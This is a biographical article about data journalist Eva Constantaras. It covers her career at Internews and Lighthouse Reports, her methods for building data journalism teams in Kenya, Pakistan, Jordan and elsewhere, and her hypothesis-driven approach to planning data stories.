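# Eva Constantaras: data journalism trainer and data editor at Lighthouse Reports

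## Career: from reporting in Latin America to Lighthouse Reports

Eva Constantaras is a data journalist and trainer, and the data editor of Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom registered in the Netherlands. Before joining Lighthouse Reports, and for a while afterwards, she advised Internews, an international organisation that supports news media, and helped newsrooms in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East set up data teams.

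Data journalism is reporting that draws a main part of its evidence from collecting and analysing data. It grew partly out of *Precision Journalism*, a 1973 book in which the American reporter Philip Meyer urged journalists to borrow the methods of social science. Meyer had done this at the Knight-Ridder newspapers in the 1960s, using surveys to explore the causes of race riots, according to Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE, 2024), an American association that helps run a yearly prize in his name.

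According to Internews (2023), the organisation's first programme, in 1982, was a satellite link that let young people in the Soviet Union and the United States talk to each other. In the early 1990s it began working with the new independent press of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It now reaches more than 100 countries, according to *Internews*, its profile on the United Nations' humanitarian news service, ReliefWeb. Its staff train journalists and advise outlets on staying solvent, and its partners range from radio stations in refugee camps to individual reporters.

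Lighthouse Reports is much younger, and it produces journalism itself. It dates from 2019, according to *Lighthouse Reports*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). It builds a "newsroom" around a subject such as the abuse of migrant workers and publishes the results jointly with partner outlets. GIJN counted 70 of them. Private foundations supply 89% of its funding, and according to its *About* page, it does not accept donors who attach conditions that restrict its journalism.

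Most of the record of Constantaras's career consists of short biographies, several of them undated, that she or an employer wrote for conferences, publishers and funders. They are good evidence of her job title on a given date but weaker evidence of what she did in the job.

### Education and first investigations

Constantaras earned a bachelor's degree at Grinnell College in Iowa, then "advanced journalism degrees" at the Universidad de Los Andes in Colombia and the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Spain. The fullest account of her education comes from the National Press Foundation, an American nonprofit that trains journalists, which doesn't give dates for the degrees. She briefed the foundation's fellows in January 2022.

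Two awards for study and research took her to the same two countries. According to a June 2016 biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China to which she contributed, she held a Google scholarship for data journalism in Spain and a Fulbright fellowship in Colombia. The biography also mentions time at UNESCO in Paris, but its wording leaves it unclear whether Fulbright, the US government's international exchange programme, paid for that too. Only the Google scholarship can be dated. *Eva Constantaras*, a 2013 conference biography from the Online News Association (ONA), a professional body for digital journalists, treats it as current. She used these periods to write training curricula for investigative and data journalism in places where reporters run high risks and have little access to data, which is more or less what she has worked on since.

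Her early reporting appeared in the *Seattle Times*, Colombia's *El Tiempo* and Spain's *El Confidencial*. By 2016 her work had also appeared in *El Mundo*, a Spanish national daily.

The first cross-border investigation in her biographies is "The Mafia's Shadow", a series about what organised crime does to the people who live near it. InSight Crime's *Displacement in Latin America* describes how it started. InSight Crime, a newsroom that covers organised crime in the Americas, used money from Internews to bring together journalists from four online outlets in the region. Their chapters on forced displacement moved from country to country:

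- In Catatumbo, on Colombia's border with Venezuela, people recalled about five families a day being driven out during the worst paramilitary violence, between 1999 and 2002.
- In the mountains of Sinaloa, in Mexico, hundreds of families fled between September 2011 and February 2012 after criminal gangs killed residents and burned houses.
- In the Petén, a huge and thinly policed province of Guatemala, the threat was to leave or be made to leave.
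- On the edges of El Salvador's cities, gangs had emptied whole rows of houses.

Other parts of the series dealt with slavery in brothels and forced conscription into gangs.

It is hard to tell how much of this was her work. ChinaFile's biography calls the series "her first cross-border investigation" but does not specify her role. Internews financed the project and employed her as an adviser by 2013, so she may have become involved through Internews, but that is a guess.

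Her biographies also differ on how the series placed for the Daniel Pearl Award, a prize for cross-border investigative reporting. ChinaFile's biography says the series was "short-listed", while Journalismfund Europe's *Eva Constantaras* (December 2025) calls her a finalist. The award is given by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), whose announcement, *Powerful cross-border stories on crime, corruption and public health* (2013), confirms that "The Mafia's Shadow" was one of six finalists chosen from dozens of submissions. The announcement credits InSight Crime with the coordination and names no individual reporter for the series. The international first prize went to three Swedish television journalists for their work on the telecoms company TeliaSonera and its dealings in Uzbekistan, according to ICIJ's *Daniel Pearl Awards*.

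### Kenya and the Internews years

By October 2013 Constantaras was Internews's data journalism adviser in Kenya. That month she led a session on data journalism in developing countries at ONA's annual conference. Ligeti (2013) covered the session for the association's student newsroom in *Data journalism in the developing world*. The audience wanted to know how to teach data literacy, win over editors, protect reporters from retaliation, and get data in a country with no law requiring public bodies to release their records. She had no simple answers. "Journalists all around the world are afraid of math," she told them, and Kenyans were no exception.

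According to Personal Democracy Media's *Eva Constantaras*, an undated profile from her time in the same job, she trained people in Latin America and East Africa on subjects including displacement and kidnapping by organised crime, election monitoring and health policy.

The best-documented journalism of this period is Land Quest, a website that went online in a test version in about 2014. It mapped European aid to Kenya alongside the profits that flow from Kenya to European companies. GIJN's *Data Journalism Project Maps Drilling Profits and Aid in Kenya* names Constantaras as one of its creators. The team's five journalists were two Europeans, two Kenyans and an American. Internews in Kenya led the project with *El Mundo* and ((o))ecoLab, a Brazilian group that built the mapping software. The European Journalism Centre financed the reporting.

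They chose Turkana and Lake Naivasha. In Turkana, in the dry north-west, many people depend on food aid, and an Anglo-Irish firm had just struck oil. Around Lake Naivasha, transnational companies grow much of Europe's supply of cut flowers, while European-funded nonprofits try to protect the lake's water and defend workers' rights. A script turned Google spreadsheets into layers of the map, so a reporter who could edit a table could update the site without a developer.

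Getting the data was the harder part. Kenya's constitution guaranteed access to information, but at the time no law enforced the guarantee. Land Quest's *About* page lists those who refused or ignored the project's requests, including three ministries, the Chamber of Mines, county officials, the Tea Board, Tullow Oil and UNESCO. The headquarters of the National Environmental Management Authority is also listed, although its Turkana office provided data. "Data access is a huge challenge for journalists in Kenya," Constantaras said at the launch. She hoped that Kenyan reporters would soon post their own investigations of land and natural resources on the site.

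ChinaFile's biography adds that GIJN, IRE and School of Data, a network that teaches data skills, "recognized" Land Quest. The word is vague and doesn't necessarily mean they gave it a prize. GIJN republished an article about the project.

After Kenya, her work broadened, though the exact sequence is unclear. In June 2016 ChinaFile published her graphic feature "Visualizing China's Aid to Africa" and described her as having managed projects across Latin America, Asia and East Africa. An undated Internews biography places her in Istanbul, and its wording is so close to ChinaFile's that it probably dates from around the same time. A contributor profile at DataJournalism.com, *Eva Constantaras*, which appears to be later, adds the Middle East to the regions where her teams had worked, and food insecurity, failed foreign aid and public health to their subjects. Another profile, *Eva Constantaras*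 on Source, a site for newsroom developers, describes her as a freelance data journalist as well as Internews's adviser. If she was freelancing throughout, that may help explain how she could later work for two organisations at once.

### The move to Lighthouse Reports

No public source gives the date on which Constantaras joined Lighthouse Reports. The earliest dated source linking her to it is a podcast page of 28 September 2021, *Eva Constanteras* (2021), which misspells her surname in its title and introduces her as a data journalist with Internews and Lighthouse Reports. She therefore joined within roughly the newsroom's first two years. In January 2022 she was still managing data projects for both organisations from Athens, according to the National Press Foundation.

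A March 2023 podcast page lists her as data editor, and her Lighthouse Reports staff page, *Eva Constantaras*, still gave that title in November 2026. Her move from Internews was gradual. She held both affiliations for at least four months, and probably much longer, before Internews disappeared from her biographies.

She also continued to work as a trainer. Journalismfund Europe's December 2025 biography lists her as data editor at Lighthouse Reports and data journalism trainer for Thibi, and places her in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Yan Naung Oak, a civic-technology and data specialist from Myanmar, founded Thibi in 2018 as a data and design consultancy, according to his talk *Reflections on Data Literacy Trainings in the Mekong Region* (2021). It helps organisations across Southeast Asia use data in decisions and storytelling, according to International Media Support's *Yan Naung Oak*, a speaker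 profile from a 2025 media conference. Patel, in the undated biography *Eva Constantaras*, also placed her in Chiang Mai and called her an "itinerant data journalist" who had spent most of her career setting up data teams in other people's newsrooms.

Thibi and Lighthouse Reports also work together. Their investigation with two Philippine outlets, "National Greenwashing Program", reached the 2026 shortlist of an international data journalism prize (Sigma Awards, *Remarkable diversity confronting some of the most urgent issues of our time*, 2026). The title plays on the National Greening Program, the Philippine government's reforestation scheme. The shortlist credits only the organisations, so it doesn't show whether Constantaras took part.

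### Investigations other than algorithms

Lighthouse Reports is best known in her field for testing the algorithms that governments use to look for welfare fraud. Her staff page lists several of those investigations alongside work on other subjects. An older version of the page listed twelve investigations, and those not about algorithms covered the European Union's border agency Frontex, the vaccination of undocumented migrants, the QAnon conspiracy movement in Europe, European surveillance technology in Myanmar and the trade in plastic waste. By November 2026 the page listed nine, including work on visas, policing and Israeli checkpoints in the West Bank. Another title on the page is "Brain waste", the usual term for skilled migrants working in jobs below their qualifications.

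The list links her to these investigations, which were all team projects, but doesn't show what she did on each one. Two of them give an idea of their range.

"Syria's 'Bloody' Phosphates" traced how smugglers got sanctioned Syrian phosphate rock, the raw material for much of the world's fertiliser, into Europe. Mohammad Bassiki, who founded the Syrian investigative outlet SIRAJ, worked on it with Lighthouse Reports and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. GIJN's archive page *Lighthouse Reports* includes a February 2023 article about the investigation. The subject is related to Constantaras's other work, as her 2025 biography lists sanctions evasion among the topics that the teams she trained have covered.

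"Chokepoints" measured the system of checkpoints and barriers that controls how Palestinians move around the West Bank. There are more than 900 of these obstacles, according to Lighthouse Reports' follow-up, *Google's Palestine Blindspot*, published on 23 November 2026. The follow-up examined why Google Maps shows drivers a clear road where there is a cement barrier. Former Google employees described an attempted fix that the company released in 2025 and shut down within days. Constantaras is not among the ten people credited on the follow-up.

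### The Sigma and Philip Meyer awards

According to her recent biographies, she has won the Sigma Award and the Philip Meyer Award. Both were for the project "Inside the Suspicion Machine", in which Lighthouse Reports, the magazine *WIRED* and the Dutch outlets Vers Beton and Open Rotterdam analysed an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations.

In January 2024 IRE announced the 2023 results of the Meyer Award, which honors the best uses of social science methods in journalism. "Inside the Suspicion Machine" took third place, behind The Markup's study of unequal internet offers in American cities and a Bloomberg investigation of British power companies, so calling it a "winner" slightly overstates the result. In March 2024 the Sigma prize committee named the Rotterdam project one of ten unranked winners from 591 entries (Sigma Awards, 2024). Both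 awarding bodies credit 24 people and list Constantaras second, after Gabriel Geiger.

Journalismfund Europe's biography also lists her as a finalist for the Gabriel García Márquez Award for innovative reporting, and the National Press Foundation's lists the Global Data Journalism Awards among the bodies that recognised her projects. Neither gives a project or year for these honours, so the biographies are the only source for them.

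## How to build a data journalism team

By 2018 Constantaras had a fairly settled method for starting a data team. The fullest version is in Internews' *Data Journalism Program Design Guidelines* (2018), which lists her as the contact and includes whole passages that also appear in articles under her byline. The goal is to set up a data unit inside an established newsroom or a university. The main course takes six to eighteen months, depending on whether trainees attend full-time.

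Before recruiting anyone, Internews spends four weeks finding out what data the country's government, universities and civil society groups already publish. Without that survey, journalists can finish a course with no data to use their new skills on.

### Choosing people

The guidelines call for a competition for 10 to 15 training places. Reporters can apply, and so can researchers from civil society groups, journalism professors and "civic hackers" (programmers who work on public-interest projects). Every applicant needs a letter in which the employer agrees to full attendance and promises to publish the results.

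Constantaras does not think data journalists need to be skilled with numbers. In *Reporting open data in Afghanistan*, an interview with the trade site Journalism.co.uk, she said that her trainees usually had a background in features or investigations, and that the best data journalists weren't necessarily "very good at math". In an interview from about 2020 with Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), she said that a beginner needn't be good at maths, a technical genius or even a journalist. She complained that "technochauvinism", the belief that technology is always the solution, had poisoned data journalism. She values passion for the subject, care in documenting each step, and the persistence to get through a lot of "grunt work".

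Her 2013 remark that journalists everywhere are afraid of maths supports the same conclusion. If nearly all of them are afraid, a trainer who recruits only the confident will find few students. Lack of skill is also a problem. Ida Jooste of Internews in Kenya told Susman-Peña for *Understanding Data* (2014) that people there didn't understand what a percentage meant. Internews' *The Promise and Challenge of Data Journalism* (2018), a study of training in Pakistan that Constantaras co-wrote, reports that several veterans with a strong record in public-interest journalism couldn't finish the course because they lacked the basic mathematics and technology to keep up.

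So her view needs qualifying. Trainees can start without mathematics, but some will fail for lack of it, which her interviews don't mention. Internews' *The Potential and Reality of Data Journalism in Developing Media Markets* sensibly suggests teaching basic numeracy first and only then judging who can go on to the technical skills.

### Choosing the length and form of training

In *Developing Data Journalists in the Developing World*, an essay for the site Source, Constantaras describes three ways to introduce data journalism where it barely exists. These are probably the "three common models" that, according to the note below the essay, she sets out in the book *Data Journalism: Inside the Global Future*.

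Boot camps are the cheapest form of training, and Internews tried them first. Trainees spend a week on the basics and go home. When a formula returns an error, the data is full of mistakes, or the charting software doesn't support the local language, they have nobody to ask. Constantaras writes that many of these trainees never produced a data story.

Other organisations placed a lone programmer who had never worked with journalists in a newsroom whose journalists had never worked with data, and they mostly continued to work separately. Susman-Peña also heard of several such failures, but she worked for Internews and Constantaras was one of her interviewees, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

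Constantaras favours the incubator, which in Kenya had two parts. One was the Data Dredger, a website that offered cleaned Kenyan data and ready-made charts that any reporter could republish. In the other, two print journalists, a television journalist, a developer and a graphic designer took four months away from their newsrooms to train and produce stories at Internews's data desk.

In the Afghanistan interview, she called a lone data journalist "not very tenable anywhere" for the same reason. The work takes reporting, statistics, design and some programming, and few people can do it all. It was even harder in Afghanistan because most journalists didn't speak English, while most tools had English menus. Much of the data was in English too, even when it came from surveys in local languages.

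Donors often ask for a course that trains trainers, hoping to multiply the effect. Constantaras (2017), in *Teaching data journalism in developing countries*, compares training trainers in countries with few or no data journalists to running a medical school without doctors. The United Nations Development Programme, for which she wrote a manual, nonetheless tried a ten-day course for university and institute teachers from eight countries. Afterwards, the teachers agreed that they would need more training before they could teach the subject.

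*Using Data Journalism to probe economics in the West Bank* (Constantaras, 2014) describes one of the shorter trainings, a three-day workshop in Ramallah.

| Programme | Length | Trainees | Published work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank, 2014 | 3 days | 20 journalists | Investigations by several trainees into the economic effects of the Israeli army's presence | Constantaras |
| Kabul, 2014 | 5 days | 13 senior journalists | One named story, on a 30% rise in gun prices before an election | Constantaras |
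| Course for teachers from eight countries | 10 days (80 hours) | University and institute staff | 6 stories and 12 visualisations produced | Constantaras |
| Myanmar, from August 2015 | Series of workshops | Journalists, activists and technologists | 41 stories and 12 advocacy publications produced | Internews |
| Kenya, 2013–14 | 16 weeks | 5 media professionals | At least five investigations | Constantaras |
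| Jordan, about 2019–20 | 200 hours over a year | Journalists and other professionals | Articles on energy, refugees and public services | ARIJ |
| Her recent programmes | 9 months | Teams of aspiring data journalists | Stories on subjects from algorithmic bias to sanctions evasion | Journalismfund Europe |

Longer courses may work better, but they also selected their trainees more carefully and gave them editing and other help with production, and the table can't separate those effects. The short workshops also weren't quite as isolated as they look. The one in Ramallah was the fourth in a series, and the Afghan trainee's outlet had a reporting grant. Constantaras took a more favorable view of week-long courses in September 2013, when she wrote that trainees could master the fundamentals in that time, though not easily.

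### Teaching

In *Developing Data Journalism in the Developing World*, Constantaras (2014) divides the training equally between specific tools and what she calls a "data news nose". She argues that where most news consists of politicians contradicting each other, reporters need practice in critical thinking and checking data before software will help them much.

In 2013 she advised trainers to keep the class on one topic and the same datasets throughout, so that trainees clean a table in one session and analyse it in the next. Nobody moves on until everyone has a clean table. Some exercises are designed to produce no story. For example, trainees calculate the change in crime per head, find that it is insignificant, and have to resist writing a headline about it. They learn statistics from other reporters' mistakes, such as confusing a total with a rate per person, or announcing a dramatic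 shift in the polls that falls within the margin of error.

In Ramallah, trainees extracted tables from the Palestinian finance ministry's PDFs and worked out which sectors had grown most in 2013. Finally, they worked in groups to examine three years of government spending and find, for example, which departments spent the largest share of their budget on wages and the least on projects.

The trainers on the Kenyan course didn't notice until halfway through that the fellows weren't asking why the system was failing, though they could analyse a dataset and write movingly about a family in trouble. Paul Wafula of *The Standard* first reported that most counties were budgeting less for health than the national government had allocated them the year before. After more training, he traced the problem to stalling, inexperience and corruption in the counties, according to Constantaras.

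### A worked example: Jordan

Internews's Data Journalism Certification Program in Jordan put most of this into practice. It provided 200 hours of training over a year, or about four hours a week.

Constantaras described the trainees to ARIJ as professionals driven to learn how to hold politicians accountable through data. She says a trainee needn't be a journalist, and one of them, Abdullah Al Shamali, was an energy expert. He wrote about the promise and pitfalls of the government's handling of renewable energy. Hazm Almazouni, a Syrian journalist, investigated why billions of dollars had failed to help Syrian refugees build better lives. They wrote for the general public, so that readers would understand energy and refugee issues when politicians made promises about them.

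The manual teaches a method of inquiry that specialists can apply to questions in their own fields. Reem Al Masri and Amr Eleraqi contributed to it, and it includes material from manuals Constantaras wrote earlier for a World Bank programme in Sudan and an Internews project in Iraq. The course has ended, but ARIJ now hosts the manual in Arabic as an open resource.

The results are harder to judge because neither Constantaras nor ARIJ says how many people started or finished the course, or whether any Jordanian newsroom kept a data desk afterwards. A different project in Jordan, run by the organisation JHR, did get an outside evaluation, for the United Nations Democracy Fund (UNDEF). With a $150,000 grant, JHR trained 11 senior journalists and 69 students or junior journalists to cover human rights with data, more than it had planned.

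### Getting the work published

The Kenyan fellows returned to their newsrooms with finished investigations and had to fight for them. Mercy Juma of the television station NTV threatened to withhold her story unless the producer broadcast it uncut. Daniel Cheseret, the developer, hosted his app about county health spending on a separate website. *The Standard* moved the app to its own site after the print story brought it many readers.

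Constantaras matches the format to the audience. Many Kenyans hadn't been to secondary school and had never learned to read a bar chart, so the fellows used simple infographics in print and kept the elaborate versions for the web. In Afghanistan, reporters often saved their charts as still images for newspapers.

Some of the Kenyan stories seem to have had an effect. Wafula found that legislators had changed the formula for a 12.3 billion shilling ($142 million) programme of cash payments to the poorest Kenyans, so that richer and poorer areas got equal shares. By his calculation, a poor person in Lamu was eight times more likely to receive money than one in Turkana. Constantaras and her co-author Jimmy Makhulo report that after the story ran, the labour minister told Wafula that 600 million shillings had gone to "ghost" recipients, and ordered an audit.

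The evidence that Juma's report on hunger in Turkana had an effect is weaker. In 2014 Constantaras wrote that the government had released 2.3 billion shillings for relief but had not carried out its long-term drought plans. Internews later said that the story "led to the passage of a more effective aid strategy", but did not name the strategy. The famine itself also gave the government a reason to send relief.

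Working with foreign partners often doesn't help journalists get around timid editors at home, as Constantaras explains in *Data Journalism Should Thrive on Cross-Border Collaborations*. She led Land Quest, an investigation of European aid and profits in Kenya. Spanish media published its findings. Kenyan editors nearly did too, but backed out for fear of angering the ministries and companies involved.

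"The Mafia's Shadow", which she says she also led, had a different problem. It ended up as four parallel investigations, each inside one country, because the teams lacked shared systems, secure ways of handling data and enough trust in each other. (Internews lists this series as a finalist for the Gabriel García Márquez award, so it is probably the project behind that line in her biographies.)

She also argues that data skills don't "rub off" on junior partners. In "Fatal Extraction", an ICIJ investigation of Australian mining companies in Africa, African reporters supplied local fact-checking and anecdotes while ICIJ's team analysed the database. Funding also tends to go to stories for Western readers. Weeks before Myanmar's 2015 election, the campaign group Global Witness published an investigation of the jade industry's ties to former military officials, some of whose peers were standing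 for office. It released the report only in English, without warning local journalists or giving them access to the original documents. Two of her trainees had to extract tables from the finished report to write about missing jade taxes.

These are a handful of cases, several of them her own. She also gives a counterexample, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, which produced "The Russian Laundromat", on money laundering, with reporters from across its region. But it works mainly with people who already have data skills, so it mostly avoids the training problem.

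### Keeping the team alive

The 2018 guidelines include four sample budgets. The most expensive, "Cadillac", pays for a full-time team of four or five, including a resident foreign adviser. In the cheapest, "bare bones", a trainer visits twice a year. Newsrooms get in-house data teams only in year five under the three larger budgets, and never under the cheapest, so a newsroom that wants its own desk by this route needs a donor willing to support it for several years.

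The best example of a team Constantaras helped build is Newsplex, at Kenya's *Daily Nation*, which former fellows and Internews staff founded after the Kenyan programme. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2017) reported that she had helped set up and train its team of four and expected it to manage on its own from then on. It was still running about five years later, when Reuters Institute's *How a new generation of women are driving a golden age*, which doesn't mention her, listed it among several Kenyan data desks.

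Newsplex's owner, Nation Media Group, is now in trouble, though. Its turnover fell from 7.6 billion shillings in 2021 to 6.2 billion in 2024, and in March 2026 its controlling shareholder agreed to sell to a Tanzanian businessman, according to Reuters Institute's *The end of an era at East Africa’s most influential newsroom* (2026). It isn't clear what the sale means for Newsplex, but slow, expensive reporting is an obvious thing to cut.

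An editor's promise doesn't guarantee much either. In Pakistan, several junior trainees were excelling, but their newsrooms didn't give them enough support despite an agreement, and Internews could not say whether the new data journalists would find a place in the market once its support ended. *Journalists and the media*, Howard and Constantaras's chapter in the 2019 book *The State of Open Data*, explains that publishers hesitate because the work is slow and costly, and nobody has found a convincing way to make it pay. Staff also have reasons to leave. Beginners get stuck making charts for senior reporters, and the top editing jobs usually go to people from the traditional newsroom.

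Newsrooms can share the cost of data journalism through a central data team, although that team still needs funding. In the European Journalism Centre's *AMA with Eva Constantaras*, she recommends such teams, like the BBC's Shared Data Unit, to prepare local datasets for smaller newsrooms.

Accounts from Kenyan data journalists support much of Constantaras's diagnosis. Years after the first fellows graduated, Juliet Atellah told the Reuters Institute that most newsrooms had no data team and left one person, sometimes helped by an intern, to collect and analyse the data, write the story and draw the charts. Constantaras had warned about this reliance on a lone data journalist. Purity Mukami, a statistician turned reporter, said that few names came to mind if you wanted to hire a data journalist in Kenya.

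Access to data also remains a problem. Kenyan officials can take months to answer freedom of information requests, and some of their records are handwritten. Constantaras's answer is to start with narrow topics and international sources. A team from Belarus found enough data on alcohol alone to occupy a class for a semester. In Afghanistan, data from foreign donors filled part of the gap, so a data desk there could lose its data and its grants at the same time.

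No outside evaluation of Constantaras's programmes seems to exist. The closest is *Data Journalism in Tanzania* (Powell, 2019), a study for the World Bank that counts Newsplex and training in Pakistan among its success stories. Powell agrees with her that short workshops don't meet newsrooms' needs. But he found that evidence on the effects of such projects was generally lacking, and warned that donors can do harm by subsidising data work without measuring whether the market will support it. That warning applies to her long courses at least as much as to boot camps, because long courses need more subsidy.

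*Data Journalism Beyond Majority World Countries*, an academic commentary, also warns against discussing such training as if these journalists were struggling to "catch up" with the West. Constantaras's lists of barriers sometimes give that impression, although she also tells Western reporters to learn from the steady coverage of inequality at outlets such as Newsplex and IndiaSpend.

Much of the money for her early courses came from the US government. The consulate in Jerusalem paid for the Ramallah series, USAID for the Kabul workshop, and the embassy in Yangon for the training in Myanmar. She used to complain mainly that donors liked boot camps and hackathons because they were visible and easy to understand. By about 2025 her complaint had broadened to include funders' influence on the choice of subject as well as the length of their grants. Patel's profile of her opens with the remark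 "Global funders come with agendas", followed by the claim that "we" avoided those agendas and spent the money on "community-driven investigations". She doesn't name a funder that interfered, and there is no sign that American officials steered the stories from Ramallah or Kabul.

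## How to choose and plan a data story

Constantaras thinks a data story should start with a question its audience wants answered. When ARIJ asked what she would tell an established reporter new to data, her examples were why the local school is failing, why nobody can get a coronavirus test and which parts of the economy are hiring. She cares most about audiences that governments serve badly. In *Data Journalism by, about and for Marginalized Communities*, her chapter for the second *Data Journalism Handbook*, she asks questions such as why Kenyans go hungry when the country has enough resources to feed everyone.

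The next step is to read what other outlets have published. Schrader (2018), in *Breaking the filter bubble with data journalism on marginalized communities*, reports that Constantaras advised a conference of data reporters to take the day's breaking news, look for the systemic problem underneath it, and check what nobody is covering and what data exists. She is also happy to copy projects, so if one worked in Kenya, her teams try it in Afghanistan.

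### Writing the hypothesis

Before analysing anything, the reporter writes down a testable statement of what they expect to find. The fullest account of this step is *A data journalist's guide to building a hypothesis* (2021), which Constantaras wrote with Anastasia Valeeva, who taught at the American University of Central Asia in Kyrgyzstan. They credit the method to Mark Lee Hunter, whose manual *Story-Based Inquiry* (second edition, 2026) first came out in 2009.

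They set four requirements for a hypothesis: data must be able to prove or disprove it, it must specify what the reporter is measuring, the data must be available, and the topic must matter to the public. "Poor people are more likely to die of coronavirus than rich people" meets the first requirement but not the second. A usable version compares death rates between neighbourhoods with low and high incomes in the latest census. Social scientists call this operationalisation, which means choosing the indicator, unit, period and area. If the records don't exist, the hypothesis has to change. For example, Brazilian reporters had data on race but not income, so they had to write about race.

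Constantaras and Valeeva don't warn that a hypothesis about poor neighbourhoods differs from one about poor people. A poorer district might have more deaths because its residents are older, for example, so finding the pattern between districts doesn't show that poverty raises a person's risk of dying.

They do warn against several other mistakes:

- A broad hypothesis, such as one about gender inequality in general, would need a book. An Indian reporter narrowed it to job losses in the sectors that employ many women.
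- A narrow one considers a single cause and ignores the rest. Rappler, in the Philippines, began with busy commercial areas as a reason for rising coronavirus cases, but also looked at breaches of health rules.
- Some hypotheses are already common knowledge. "The procurement process is corrupt" surprises nobody, so the Afghan agency Pajhwok examined inflated prices for particular medical supplies.

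In her slides for a January 2022 talk, *What Makes an Engaging, Award-Winning Data Project*, Constantaras adds that a hypothesis keeps a story "data-driven, not data-decorated". She also promises that it "virtually guarantees" a story, which is a slightly worrying thing to promise. A reporter who expects a story has a reason to find one. The 2021 guide's answer is that a disproved hypothesis probably still makes a compelling story, perhaps a more surprising one. Sometimes it does, but her own classroom exercise in which the change in crime turns out to be insignificant seems a better safeguard. (The Rotterdam welfare investigation later put hypothesis testing to more statistical use.)

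According to her biography at Journalismfund Europe, her nine-month programmes follow "her Masterfile process", which the biography doesn't describe. The name may come from Masterfile, an Excel template made by Luuk Sengers, who helped create Story-Based Inquiry. Marshall describes the template in *Tool of the week*. The reporter enters the hypothesis on the first page and uses linked sheets to track sources, interviews and unanswered questions, so that every fact in the finished story can be traced to a document or a person. It is a guess that Constantaras's process uses this template.

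### Measuring the problem, impact, causes and solution

The reporter then breaks the hypothesis into questions to answer with the data. Constantaras calls this "interviewing your data" and groups the questions by how big the problem is, whom it affects, what causes it and what might solve it. The Jordan course's manual teaches much the same sequence. ARIJ's *Data Journalism Training of Trainers (ToT)* (2020), a call for applications to a four-day course on teaching from the manual, lists three lessons: writing a hypothesis, writing interview questions for a dataset, and answering them in Excel.

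Constantaras and Valeeva demonstrate the questions by working backwards from a finished story. Pública, a Brazilian nonprofit outlet, had reported that only 108 of the 1,228 municipalities containing indigenous land had an intensive-care bed. From this and other findings, they reconstruct a hypothesis about an acute health crisis and eleven questions that would test it. The exercise is useful, but the hypothesis is theirs, and Pública may not have started from one. Five of the questions concern causes and only one concerns solutions, and the answers to that one are recommendations, such as building field hospitals, rather than measurements.

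A Pakistani story that Constantaras often uses covers all four groups better. Abdul Salam Afridi, a developer turned journalist, investigated the national programme of technical and vocational education and training (TVET) in 2017 for News Lens' *TVET Reform programmes targeting wrong skills*. Its hypothesis might be that most graduates can't find work because the courses train them for trades in which few employers are hiring.

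| Measure | Question | What Afridi reported |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | How big and how expensive is it? | About six in ten graduates were unemployed, and about 6 of the 12 billion rupees spent were wasted |
| Impact | Who loses? | Graduates such as an electrical engineer who drives a taxi, and women, for whom many reserved places stayed empty |
| Causes | Why does it happen? | Courses didn't match job advertisements, and nobody tracked whether graduates found work in their field |
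| Solution | What has worked elsewhere? | A United Nations programme in Karachi, where about 3,700 of 6,000 graduates found jobs |

The evidence on causes showed no general shortage of jobs, since employers had advertised half a million for 300,000 graduates. But there were 82,000 advertisements for drivers of light vehicles and only 6,000 trained drivers, while there were only 2,000 advertisements for 36,000 computer students.

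Afridi puts unemployment at "about half" in one place and six in ten in another. Job advertisements also leave out self-employment, which accounted for two in ten graduates. He opens by saying that more than 15,000 trainee beauticians won't find jobs, but he gives no count of beauticians' jobs, and the one beautician he quotes had opened her own parlour. The mismatch for drivers and computer students is large enough to stand despite these problems, but the claim about beauticians may not be sound.

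Constantaras credits the story with changing the programme, writing in the Handbook chapter that the government did its own analysis, reached the same conclusion and quickly overhauled the courses. But the change had already begun when Afridi published. The owner of a training institute told him that the authorities were introducing courses based on demand, and the government and GIZ, the German development agency that supported the programme, said that aligning the courses with demand would take at least another year. GIZ also lists a national qualifications framework, meant to make training more relevant, among its results for 2011–2016. Afridi's story may have added some pressure. K4DD's *Effectiveness of Skills-Focused Programmes in Pakistan* (2025) still found training out of line with what industry needs.

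### Reporting in dangerous places

In *How Pakistani Journalists Subvert Danger — and the Narrative — with Data*, an April 2018 GIJN article about her two years of work in Pakistan's most dangerous regions, Constantaras writes that trainees everywhere want to investigate corruption. She steers them away from it because, she argues, corruption isn't usually news where the rule of law is weak, and exposing it may help nobody while putting the reporter at risk. *Showing the way*, Siddiqui's paper for the Reuters Institute, describes death threats, prison sentences and lawsuits against Pakistani investigative reporters. Constantaras says in her 2022 slides that three countries, which she doesn't name, have kicked her out over her data journalism.

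Her alternative is to show how misspent money affects citizens. Adnan Aamir, a journalist in Balochistan, compared the Pakistani province, which has a long-running insurgency, with the neighbouring tribal areas. He found that people in Balochistan were sicker, poorer and less educated despite heavy spending on roads. He couldn't get the procurement data that might have identified the thieves, and Constantaras doubts that he would have risked publishing it.

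His follow-up, published by Balochistan Voices (2018), compared the number of people killed over ten years in highway accidents (2,238) and in suicide bombings (488). Highway police patrolled only 515 of the province's 4,565 kilometres of highway, none of the highways had a divider between the lanes, and there was nowhere along them to treat the injured. The comparison leaves out shootings and other kinds of bombing, but RFE/RL later reported it as a comparison with terrorism in general.

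Constantaras presents the story as a success for the indirect method. Aamir had offered the government "an easy way to save face", and on 18 March 2018, a few weeks after he published, the National Highway Authority signed an agreement to set up five trauma centres.

There is good reason to doubt that the story caused the agreement, although the timing suggests it might have. Aamir reported that civil society groups had been demanding trauma centres since January 2016, and Newsline (2017) had covered the same demand. He also quoted Aziz Jamali, head of the provincial health organisation PPHI, who already planned to use 50 clinics near the highways for emergency care.

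It is also unclear whether the agreement produced the centres that now exist. In April the federal authority planned to build 14 centres across two provinces within six months, according to The Express Tribune's *NHA to establish 14 emergency response centres* (2018). But the centres that The Express Tribune's *MERCs established on highways* describes as working since October 2019 came from a provincial programme. The News on Sunday's *Saving lives* credits the provincial government with taking the initiative in what was supposed to be a federal responsibility, and Jamali ran the project.

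Constantaras also advises reporters to focus on institutions that hold themselves to a higher standard, because they are safer to criticise and more likely to respond. These are often foreign donors. Her main example is Mercy Juma's 2014 television report on hunger in Turkana. Juma combined climate, farming and health data from ministries, donors and the Kenyan Red Cross with three days of filming among hungry families. She found that one year's spending on emergency food aid could pay for a programme to give the whole county, nearly a million people, a sustainable food supply.

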